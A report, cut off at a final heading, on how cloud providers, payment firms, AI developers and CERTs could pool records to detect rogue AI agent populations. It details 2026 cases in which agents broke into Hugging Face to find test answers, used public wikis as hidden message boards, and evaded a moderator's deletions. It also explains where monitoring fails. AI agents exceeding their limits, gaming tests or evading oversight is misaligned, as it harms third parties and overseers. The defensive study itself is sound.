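# Combining the warning signs of a rogue AI agent population held by cloud providers, payment firms, AI developers and CERTs

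## A rogue agent population and the institutions that would each see part of it

A rogue agent population is a group of AI agents, which may copy themselves, that act without the authorization or control of any developer or operator. An AI agent here means a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, such as a web browser, with little or no human direction. Such a population would need computers to run on and usually money to pay for them, so it would leave traces with the companies that rent out computers, move money or run AI models, and with the teams that handle reports of computer intrusions. Each would hold part of the evidence, and early detection may depend on whether anyone can combine the parts.

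In a hypothetical case, forty agents, all copies of one program, are running with nobody in charge of them. They rent six small servers from a cloud provider and pay in a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer ties its value to a currency such as the dollar. They reason by sending requests to a large AI model hosted by its developer. They use the servers to probe public websites for data and weak points.

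The cloud provider sees a new account with six servers, whose bills are paid and whose processors are busy day and night. Thousands of its customers look like that, including any small firm that leaves a data job running. The payment firm that turned the stablecoin into dollars sees a new customer transferring a small sum, $340, from a nine-day-old wallet. The AI developer sees an account sending requests at all hours, mostly about code and web pages, as much ordinary business software does. A university library finds several hundred odd requests in its web server's log. Its administrator forwards the log to the national computer emergency response team (CERT), where it joins a queue of similar reports, because automated scanners probe nearly every public website.

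Each of these records covers only part of the activity. An analyst with all four would see that the library's visitor came from one of the six servers, that the requests to the AI model came from the same six, and that the $340 paid for them. Together, the records would show one operation that rents, pays and probes around the clock, with no reachable person behind the account. But no institution in the case has more than one of the records, and none has a reason to ask for the others.

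### What the term covers and what such a population needs

The definition leaves out two related problems. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control, sets aside malicious use, in which people direct an AI system to do harm. It also describes an agent that an organization deploys on purpose and that drifts beyond its instructions. The study treats this drift as the more urgent thing to watch for because it requires no capability that AI systems lack today. Detecting it is a different problem, though, because the agent has legitimate access and most of the evidence is inside one organization.

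Malicious use can turn into a rogue population if a person releases self-copying agents and then loses the means to stop them. A cloud provider could hardly tell from its own records whether that had happened yet. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) treats human release and self-directed copying as separate threats that lead to the same end state, a spreading population "that no one owns and no one can easily shut down."

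To persist, a population needs compute (processors to run on), a model, money and network access. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built the RepliBench tests at the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, divided autonomous replication into obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing the copy on new machines and staying there for long periods. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds earning money and adapting to security measures. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), agents need continuing income to pay for servers, storage, transaction fees and running the model. The paper predicts that they will rely on cryptocurrency because they have no legal identity to open a bank account with.

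An agent can meet some of these needs in more than one way, and its choice determines who sees it. If it rents servers, the cloud provider and the payment firm each have a record. If it takes over other people's devices, it pays no one, and the victims and whichever CERT they contact have the evidence. How it gets access to a model matters just as much. Inference providers are companies that run a model on their own machines and answer requests sent to it. Bollinger and colleagues called traffic to these providers the most reliable structural detection point now available, arguing that advanced reasoning runs through a small number of cloud companies.

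That reasoning holds only for agents that depend on a hosted model. Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that a model with nine billion parameters, small by current standards, got itself or a similar model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. They were concerned about cheap household devices such as Android TV boxes. A population running on those devices would send nothing to an inference provider. It would also have to use a weaker model, so the most capable agents may remain the easiest for a hosting company to see.

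### Whether one exists

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a self-sustaining rogue agent population. In June, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that they could not check their methods against real incidents because none had been confirmed. Smaller breaches of control have since become known. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined agents' hack of the AI company Hugging Face, and TechSpot's *OpenAI agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board* (2026) covered agents' takeover of DseWiki, a German programming wiki. In October, Sourbut wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) that agents have broken into other people's systems and out of their own confines, while full escape remains "hypothetical but perhaps nearby."

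Later warnings still concern the future. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, found that GLM-5.2, a much larger model than the ones they expect to spread on household devices, could complete the full replication cycle in simplified tests. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story, noted that the researchers had removed some security steps. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer completed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect these smaller models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that rogue agents could take over the internet, as IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reported.

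METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed agents in use inside four large AI companies in February and March. According to URIBurner's summary of the *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR concluded that those agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them robust against a determined effort to shut them down. The finding is nine months old, and models have improved a good deal since.

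The lack of a confirmed case is only partly reassuring. A large, destructive population would probably be discovered through its victims, but a small, quiet one might go unconfirmed because confirming it would take records from several places. Bollinger and colleagues found no institution that combines the relevant kinds of evidence for this purpose.

### Who holds the records

Cloud providers, such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, rent out computers by the hour. They hold billing details, complaints about customers' servers, and telemetry (records of system use, such as logins, network traffic and processor load). They often do not know what program a customer is running, or why.

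Payment firms include banks, card processors, and stablecoin issuers and exchanges. They see who paid whom, when and how much, but seldom what the money was for beyond the merchant's name. Many must by law check their customers' identities and file confidential suspicious activity reports with the country's financial intelligence unit.

Most large AI developers are also inference providers. Their logs can contain an agent's requests and the model's replies, which reveal more about what the agent is doing than billing or network records do. But other companies also host models with public weights, so a developer may never see the traffic of a model it trained.

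CERTs receive and handle reports of security incidents for a country or a company. Carnegie Mellon University set up the first in 1988, after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the early internet. A CERT knows mainly what victims and other security teams choose to tell it.

A hub is any body that receives fragments from several institutions and tries to combine them. National CERTs do some of this work, and the United States has two other long-standing kinds of hub. Fusion centers are state or local offices that combine police, federal and other information about threats, and most date from the years after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Information sharing and analysis centers, or ISACs, are membership bodies through which firms in one sector exchange threat information. Much of that information consists of indicators, which are shareable details such as an IP address,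 a domain or a file fingerprint. Nobody designed either kind of hub with AI agents in mind, and an ISAC for banks would ordinarily have no access to the cloud provider's or the library's records in the invented case.

### Signal, noise and rarity

In all these records, the signal is whatever the rogue agents caused, and the noise is everything else that resembles it. Servers that run constantly are a weak signal because much legitimate software runs them that way too. Bollinger and colleagues rated continuous activity at a pace no human could keep up as low in detection value because it is easy to mimic. An institution can nearly always reduce false alarms, where it flags innocent customers, by accepting more missed detections, where rogue agents go unnoticed, and vice versa. A cloud provider that investigates every new account with busy processors will miss little, but it will spend most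 of its time investigating legitimate startups.

The share of flags that are false alarms depends on the base rate, which is how common rogue agents are among all the accounts being tested. Suppose a cloud provider has a million accounts and rogue agents control ten of them. Its test catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one ordinary account in a hundred. The test will flag about 10,000 ordinary accounts along with the nine, so only about one flag in 1,100 will be correct. No company would suspend customers on those odds, and few could afford to investigate every flag.

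These figures are invented, but real searches also find few cases. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank whose work Bollinger and colleagues describe, searched more than 183,000 chatbot transcripts that users had posted publicly. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, or fewer than four in a thousand, and scheming in a conversation is far milder than an escape.

A record from another institution can help distinguish rogue accounts from innocent ones. If the AI developer has a test of the same quality, and its errors are independent of the cloud provider's, then about 100 of the 10,000 innocent accounts would fail both tests, as would eight of the ten rogue ones. People could examine that many cases by hand. The improvement depends on matching accounts at the developer to accounts at the cloud provider. It is smaller if both tests react to the same harmless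 thing, such as software that runs all night.

### The steps from a fragment to a response

Fusion means matching fragments from several institutions and combining them into one judgment. For it to stop anything, six things have to happen.

1. Observe. An institution has to record the activity, keep the record and notice that it is odd. The library did so, but many website operators never read their logs.
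2. Link. Someone has to estimate whether records in different places concern the same agents, a task that statisticians call record linkage. The server address does this work in the invented case. Without a common detail of that sort, the match becomes a matter of probability.
3. Weigh. Someone has to judge how strongly each record points to rogue agents and how easily an ordinary cause would explain it, with the base rate in mind.
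4. Share. The holder has to pass the fragment, or enough of it to be useful, to somebody outside. Law, contracts and the fear of embarrassment all bear on this.
5. Assemble. A hub has to put the fragments together and reach one judgment that others will trust.
6. Act in time. Somebody with the power to suspend servers, freeze funds or cut off access to a model has to use it before the population has outgrown those measures.

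In practice, the steps don't strictly follow the order listed. Two companies cannot link their records until at least one has shared something, and members will usually go back to look for more after a hub makes its first rough judgment.

The steps do form a chain, however, so strength in one does little to make up for failure in another. If each step independently succeeded 90% of the time, all six would succeed together only about 53% of the time. At 80% per step, the figure falls to 26%. These estimates somewhat overstate the risk of missing the agents by chance, because agents that stay active for weeks keep producing records, and an analyst who overlooks one may catch the next. But they understate the effect of persistent obstacles. If a payment firm's lawyers forbid it to pass on a report, it will withhold the hundredth fragment as well as the first, and better statistics at the hub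 will not help.

In one episode from 2026, nearly the only missing step was linking public records to a known group of AI agents. From at least March, the records of urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses for threats, contained traces of AI agents at work. Anyone could have read them, but nobody made the link until September, when Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) connected some of the traces to the group in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. The hacking attempts in those records were minor and apparently failed, so the delay seems to have done little harm.

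Delay is more harmful when agents copy themselves. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to be slow, doubling over days, but hard to stop because there would be no central point to switch off. If it doubled every three days and nothing got in its way, ten infected devices would become about ten thousand in a month. Linking, sharing and assembling the fragments would add days to the detection delay, which is the time between the start of an activity and the alarm it triggers. If a hub needed a month to reach a correct judgment, the people who received it would face a population about a thousand times the size of the one that left the first fragment.

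## Two incidents of 2026 in which separate organizations held the pieces

In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI's AI agents acted outside their instructions on other people's systems, and each time several organizations had records of the activity well before anyone combined them. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Between May and July, another group of agents posted thousands of messages to one another on DseWiki, the German programming wiki. Enough dates are public to measure how long it took to connect the records.

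Neither group was a self-sustaining population. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, in training runs and tests its staff had started, so they rented no servers and needed no income. Banks and stablecoin issuers therefore had nothing to contribute, and the incidents give no evidence about how useful payment records would be. OpenAI could also end the activity by stopping the runs, which nobody could do with agents that paid for their own servers.

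### Hugging Face, July 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test they were taking, ExploitGym, which measures whether an AI agent can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had been getting signs of trouble for weeks. According to its technical report on the incident, an internal team noticed around May 26 that agents were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Late on July 4 the agents' traffic knocked out an internal server. An alert followed on July 5, and responders found signs that an intruder had gained administrator-level control. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on July 7.

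One company held all of these records but did not combine them. The responders on June 27 had seen that agents were using the server as a message board. According to OpenAI, however, its incident response leaders did not know about the board or understand what it meant when they dealt with the outage a week later. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

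Hugging Face probably also had traces from before July. On May 13 and May 26, OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face credentials that were already public, and on May 26 they also created a repository there. OpenAI has found no evidence tying the May 26 activity to the July break-in. In Hugging Face's logs, that activity would have looked much like customers using their own accounts.

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The first was at 02:28 UTC on July 9 and the last at 14:14 UTC on July 13, according to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI dated the agents' first access to the open internet to July 8. The dates may differ only because of time zones, since 02:28 UTC on July 9 was still the evening of July 8 in California.

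The agents first got inside Hugging Face's production systems on July 11. They worked from a container, a sealed-off environment for running programs, on the machines of Modal, which rents out computing power. One of Modal's customers had left the container open to the internet. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents did not breach Modal itself. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the container and matched them with Hugging Face's own. This small-scale fusion let them trace the campaign back to two days before the break-in.

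Other companies held smaller pieces. From July 9 to July 13, the agents stored files in a customer's account at a firm that OpenAI calls only Organization 1. In a July 28 update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had used four accounts on four outside services in the incident, along with public text-sharing and screenshot sites. OpenAI had also told JFrog on July 6 about a flaw in the JFrog server software involved in the July 4 outage. A storage firm in this position would have seen a customer saving files, and a text-sharing site would have seen a visitor pasting text, so neither would have had much reason to contact anyone.

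#### How Hugging Face noticed and what AI added

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own. It triages its security telemetry with a large language model, which separates likely threats from daily noise. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the alarm came from correlating the signals the model flagged.

The date of detection is less certain than the rest. Tom's Hardware, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests detection on Saturday, July 11. But Hugging Face wrote on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week." After the attack, it made serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so an early signal may have gone unread over the weekend.

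AI also sped up the investigation. Hugging Face ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline, extract indicators, trace which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The company reported doing in hours what would usually take days. That saving is an estimate, because nobody did the same work by hand for comparison, but the volume of events makes it believable. Hugging Face later wrote in its technical timeline that it had to correlate thousands of weak signals across several systems, and that the one successful path was hidden among thousands of failures.

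Hugging Face first tried commercial models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines. Zhou and Freeman later ran their replication tests on the same model. A hub that relied on hosted models to read attack logs could lose hours to similar refusals.

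Despite this analysis, Hugging Face did not know which model had driven the agents when it disclosed the break-in on July 16. By then it had reported the break-in to law enforcement. It considered two possibilities: a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight model with no safeguards. The agents turned out to come from a developer's internal test, which Hugging Face had not mentioned as a possibility.

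#### How the two companies made the link

After reading the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 to find out, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached its data. Each company now held part of the evidence about the same agents, but neither realized it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to July 16, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI's later technical report gives July 17.

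On July 19 OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, about unusual use of internal accounts. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but at first saw no connection to Hugging Face. Their investigation led them to the storage account at Organization 1, where on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intruder, and that its investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's server and the same Organization 1 account.

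OpenAI took the credentials alone as a sign that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The server name and the storage account also matched, which made coincidence hard to believe. This was the easiest kind of record linkage, because both sides held identical, unusual details and only had to compare them. The match was unplanned. It came from the routine courtesy of warning another company that its passwords have leaked, and it worked because both companies had kept their records. If the server name was already in Hugging Face's files on July 17, a slightly longer conversation that day could have produced the same result.

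OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21. Tom's Hardware counted ten days from the July 11 weekend to OpenAI's admission, which matches the date of the public announcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted the five days between the two companies' public statements. The police response in the meantime is unknown. The FBI declined to comment to Forlini, so it is unclear whether any government body had a second piece of evidence to compare with Hugging Face's report.

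Outsiders have checked only part of this chronology. Two METR staff members and a scientist from the AI safety group Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, but Redwood Research said they focused mostly on July 7 to July 13. The earlier incidents and OpenAI's investigation were outside their scope. OpenAI is the only public source for the alerts of May, June and July 19, though it is unlikely to have invented them because they reflect badly on the company.

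### DseWiki, May to September 2026

The evidence on DseWiki was public from the start. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives the dates reported by the researchers who found it. Agents made test posts on a different wiki on May 11 and began leaving lists of links on DseWiki on May 24. On June 2 a moderator noticed the posts and began removing them as spam. Activity surged on June 16, with about 13,000 edits over the next week, and fell to zero on June 22, apart from a last burst on July 1 and 2. The agents were working on timed research questions and sharing the answers with one another. Security Affairs' *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure* put the total at 15,000 to 18,000 edits.

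Spam was a sensible diagnosis, because old wikis that anyone can edit attract a lot of it, and a list of links on a dormant site looks like spam. The posts became stranger as the month went on. On June 19 an agent warned the others that someone seemed to be deleting pages in alphabetical order, and agents started making backup copies. Spam programs do not normally post about a moderator's deletions, so by then the wiki contained a strong clue that this was something else. But the moderator was a volunteer busy with the cleanup, and had no obvious person to tell.

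Two large companies were better placed to recognize the agents. Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, and a cloud provider can look up which customer was using an address at a given time. OpenAI had the agents' full logs. It also seems to have looked at the wiki. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that visitors from OpenAI's network addresses came to the site just before all activity stopped, and concluded that the company knew about the wiki before the Hugging Face break-in.

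*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by the Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter, gives a somewhat different account. Two people familiar with the matter told them that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks" before September 4, and the researchers described repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode. Both accounts can be true, since an engineer may have seen the wiki in June and stopped a run without anyone senior hearing about it until August. The visits are good evidence that someone at OpenAI opened the pages, but weaker evidence of what the company as a whole understood.

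#### Discovery by outsiders

After the Hugging Face break-in, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader turned AI researcher, began looking for agents on the open web. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website such agents might be able to post to, and worked through its suggestions. This search, rather than an alert, led them to DseWiki in late August. They published on September 4 with two co-authors.

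They relied on several kinds of evidence to tie the posts to OpenAI, none of which would have been enough alone. The posts arrived faster than people could write them and dealt with the narrow technical questions that AI companies use in tests, which suggested that agents wrote them but not who owned the agents. The posters called themselves agents, and about half had names that suggested a connection with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher." According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), there were 3,700 such self-given names in all. But a prankster or a rival could have chosen these names. The server logs pointed to Azure, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do a vast number of other customers. The visits from OpenAI's own addresses were harder to explain away, because a company has little reason to keep returning to a dormant German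 wiki.

Before publication, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company could not comment on a report it had not seen. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI had disclosed relevant incidents, and that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that incident. OpenAI removed the doubt about DseWiki on September 5, when it confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards and said such incidents called for more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). A few days later it promised a framework for reporting such incidents.

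Critics disputed that the company had been free to stay silent. Thomas Larsen, one of the report's authors, thought OpenAI should have reported the wiki at once. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, asked whether the episode proved the need for mandatory disclosure. Four people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that attempts inside OpenAI to widen the investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation.

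The dispute over whether the two incidents were related matters for combining warning signs. Mowshowitz argued that the wiki posts were missing pieces of the Hugging Face story, partly because they explained where the later agents got the habit of starting names with "zz." Agents on DseWiki had put those letters in front of page titles so that the moderator, who worked alphabetically, would reach them last. The shared habit suggests that the two groups learned from a common source, perhaps through training. It doesn't show that they were one operation, so OpenAI's statement that the incidents were separate could be accurate in that narrower sense. But an investigator with only the July records would have seen the odd prefix without finding a reason for it.

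### The search for other sites

The researchers published their data along with their findings. Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had given the data to an AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that by September 10 the group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds were a handful of posts, and much of the material lacked independent confirmation.

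Other people were searching at the same time. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reviewed the work of six investigators or groups. Many looked for strings of data from DseWiki that also appeared on other sites at about the same time. Others matched usernames, or looked for attempts to answer the same obscure questions, such as ones about cancer rates in Iowa. Some could trace posts to Azure addresses.

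These methods differ in strength. A long, meaningless string is very unlikely to appear on two unrelated sites in the same week by chance. A shared username is weaker evidence. A question about Iowa could come from a student, though few students would also post it on a Polish programmer's personal website.

Counts of the websites the agents reached therefore varied. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) gave at least 12. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not check every claim, but all the investigators it spoke to put the number above ten, and most agreed on a core of wikis, text-storage sites and link-shortening services run by Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto.

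The volunteers managed this without access to anyone's private records, because the agents had written in public. They could read the posts, but without those records they could not see who was running the agents. When Axios wrote about the volunteers, they had not traced most of the new sites to any company, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

Most of the people who could have added private records were not involved in the discussion. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, hosts six of the affected wikis, including DseWiki, and so could compare activity across them. He told Reuters in September that OpenAI had not contacted him. Vanderbilt did not answer Reuters' questions, and Toronto said it was looking into the matter. Several site owners did not respond, including a teacher who had set up the chemistry wiki in 2008, and some may never have known that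 their sites held evidence.

### What Wikimedia found in its own logs

Earlier reports gave the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, a reason to search its own systems, and it had the staff to do so. It published its findings on October 5. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, described edits that agents had made without the approval Wikipedia requires for bots, and failed attempts to compromise Etherpad, a shared note-taking tool that the foundation hosts. Other agents had used Etherpad for notes on their tasks, though these notes did not appear to develop into coordination. Agents had also sent millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of data queries. The foundation found no sign that agents had compromised its systems or data.

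Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) emphasized that the foundation only "believes" OpenAI operated the agents. The foundation also said the agents' traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage on May 13 of the service that answers queries to Wikidata, Wikimedia's structured database. Januschewsky's *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not confirmed the attribution and that its own review could not verify that the agents played any part in the outage. A spokesperson said OpenAI was analyzing the activity with the foundation. Until that analysis produces a result, the outage is at most a possible piece of the evidence.

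Whatever caused the overload in May, the engineers dealing with it had no particular reason to ask whether the traffic came from misbehaving agents. By autumn they did, and they could go back to the logs. The foundation was concerned about how much effort the search had taken and said many websites lacked the resources for one. It asked AI companies to make their agents easy for website owners to identify. That would help with agents whose developer wants them to behave, but a rogue population would have no reason to keep identifying itself.

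### How long the links took

The delays depend heavily on where one starts and stops counting.

| Incident | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI team notices agents' messages, about May 26 | Companies make the link, July 20 | 55 |
| Hugging Face | Outage at OpenAI, July 4 | Companies make the link, July 20 | 16 |
| Hugging Face | First recovered action, July 9 | Companies make the link, July 20 | 11 |
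| Hugging Face | Hugging Face shuts the agents out, July 13 | Companies make the link, July 20 | 7 |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face goes public, July 16 | Companies make the link, July 20 | 4 |
| DseWiki | First posts, May 24 | Researchers publish, September 4 | 103 |
| DseWiki | Moderator starts deleting, June 2 | Researchers publish, September 4 | 94 |
| DseWiki | Main activity stops, June 22 | Researchers publish, September 4 | 74 |
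| Wikimedia | Partial outage, May 13 | Foundation publishes, October 5 | 145 |

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff needed about a day to match the signs and reach the right conclusion once they were investigating the July 19 alert. Most of the 11 days went by because OpenAI was not looking. Januschewsky reported OpenAI's estimate that automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the attack. If that is right, better monitoring at OpenAI would have saved more time than any hub could.

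DseWiki took far longer, and its victims had much less reason to investigate junk on a dormant wiki, which people just clean up, than a company with a security team has to investigate a break-in. The 103 days also combine two delays. If the visits from OpenAI's addresses mean that someone at the company had recognized the agents by June 22, the link took at most 29 days, and nobody outside the company was told for the other 74. A hub could have shortened the second delay only if OpenAI had been willing or obliged to report to it.

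In the seven days after Hugging Face shut the agents out, the test runs continued at OpenAI. On July 19, agents using a different internal model found material that the earlier ones had left behind and regained administrator access to the company's server. None of these agents were copying themselves to new machines. If they had been, and their number had doubled every three days, it would have grown about fivefold in that week and about thirteenfold over the full 11 days.

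Once the link was made, OpenAI could act directly on the computers where the agents ran. It blocked ExploitGym on July 20 and reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models by July 23. Even on its own machines, it had missed one version, which it found and shut down on July 29.

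## What cloud providers and AI developers can see

In both incidents the agents ran on OpenAI's own machines, so the company could find them once it looked. If a population had left its developer's machines, the companies most likely to have records of it would be cloud providers and the developers of any hosted models it used.

### Records at a cloud provider

A cloud provider's first record of a customer is the sign-up, which includes a name, an email address, a payment method and the applicant's network address. Rogue agents might open a dozen accounts within minutes, or use the same card for all of them. Fraudsters do that too, to collect free trial credit or run servers on stolen cards, and a software company may open a dozen accounts for a dozen projects. Fraud teams already look for these patterns and could well close a rogue agent's account without realizing that an AI was using it.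 They would then record the case as card fraud, and nobody would have a reason to check what the servers had been doing.

Billing records matter most when agents run their own model, because that takes graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, which are expensive to rent. A cybersecurity director interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues named spikes in GPU use and unauthorized new hardware as the most visible signs of such an agent. But a young AI company's GPU use grows in much the same way. If the agents have broken into a customer's account, the bill goes to the victim, who may not look at it until the end of the month.

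Cryptocurrency mining is a well-known alternative explanation for high processor load, since it also runs rented processors at full capacity for days, often on stolen accounts. Cloud providers have years of experience finding miners, and their methods would be more likely to detect agents that run their own model than agents that use a hosted one. With a hosted model, the heavy computation happens on the inference provider's machines, and the rented server may do little more than pass messages back and forth.

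Network flow records list which addresses a server exchanged data with, when, and how much, but not the content, which encryption usually hides anyway. According to Bollinger and colleagues, a spreading agent's traffic would resemble a swarm of bots, but search engines and security researchers also contact thousands of machines a day. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking criminal who used ten rented Amazon servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys. The flow records alone would also have been consistent with a company that analyses apps.

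Unlike other warning signs, abuse complaints come from somebody outside who has already judged the activity harmful. They arrive late and often give only an address and a time. Providers commonly forward a complaint to the customer and ask for an explanation, which helps little if the customer is the agent.

None of these records shows what program is running. The provider controls the hardware, so it could in principle look further. Google Cloud offers customers a service that scans their servers' memory from the outside for cryptocurrency-mining software, which works because mining programs are well known. One of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees noted that agents increasingly write their own infrastructure for each deployment, which leaves no common signature to search for. Another thought that agents have recognizable habits, such as preferring certain domain names or putting misplaced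 emojis in system health checks. Both could be right if the code varies while the habits persist, but the emoji evidence is a single anecdote.

Providers also can't simply look for anything unusual. An engineer who had worked for years on automatically flagging odd server and browser behavior told Bollinger and colleagues, "we never really succeeded at that." Signatures that people wrote for known threats had worked better, but no case of a rogue population has been confirmed, so people have nothing to base a signature on.

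### Records at an AI developer

An AI developer that hosts its own model can store each prompt and reply and run classifiers (programs that sort text by type) on them. Google counters abuse of its Gemini models by using classifiers, building protections into the model and closing malicious accounts.

Users can be frank in what they type to a model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that used a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one business customer's direct connection to the model. Some users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer." The scammers' messages suggested that they were handling hundreds of targets at a time, but OpenAI could not verify this because its main evidence was the messages themselves.

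A rogue agent's requests might be just as informative. A language model doesn't remember earlier requests unless the software around it supplies a memory, so each prompt usually has to include the agent's goal and recent history. Even so, a rogue agent working on a narrow coding task may send nothing suspicious, while a professional security tester's legitimate work may look like an attack. Hugging Face's investigators ran into this latter problem in July, when hosted models refused to help them read attack logs. Prompts and replies may also go unrecorded, because some providers let enterprise customers turn off this logging altogether, according to Bollinger and colleagues.

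#### Accounts that belong together

Developers sometimes ban a single account, but they also look for clusters of accounts that the same people or programs seem to control. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters whose users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese. In one, the users' vocabulary matched that of China's public security system. OpenAI also found accounts on X that posted the generated text and reposted one another. In a February case, users were active mostly during mainland Chinese business hours.

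Many of these clues depend on human habits, such as keeping office hours, that rogue agents would not have. Clues from infrastructure should carry over better to agents. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account whose email address had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. Anthropic connected about 70 fake news websites to a single operator's account because the sites shared hosting. Agents that reused an address or a server to economize would leave the same kind of link.

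Spreading work across accounts weakens the signal in each. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in order to train their own models on the answers. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so the campaign's unusual volume was visible only in the total.

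#### Stolen keys

An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request so that the provider knows which customer to bill. Anyone who steals the key can send requests in the customer's name. Anthropic found that criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, had used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to run a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties, so the activity was mixed into the key owners' normal traffic. The keys came from customers' systems, not from Anthropic's.

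Rogue agents using a stolen key would not have to pay for a model, and the records would show an innocent company's name. The key's owner might notice a larger bill or requests at odd hours, but a company that already runs many automated tools might miss both.

Some services pool many accounts or keys behind one address. Google found that hackers it links to China were using such services, which can hide an individual user's pattern of activity from the model provider. It suggested that providers look for the services' network infrastructure. Providers would find the pool more easily this way than the agents in it, since such tools also have legitimate uses.

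#### A developer's own agents

A developer has the fullest view of agents it runs itself. Its logs can contain an agent's step-by-step reasoning, its tool calls and how much text it processed. One engineer suggested to Bollinger and colleagues that a telling sign would be an agent that keeps running code but saves and submits less and less of it. An outsider would see none of this. But even a developer with these logs may not read them in time. OpenAI, for example, was slow to recognize its own agents.

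### How long developers take to notice

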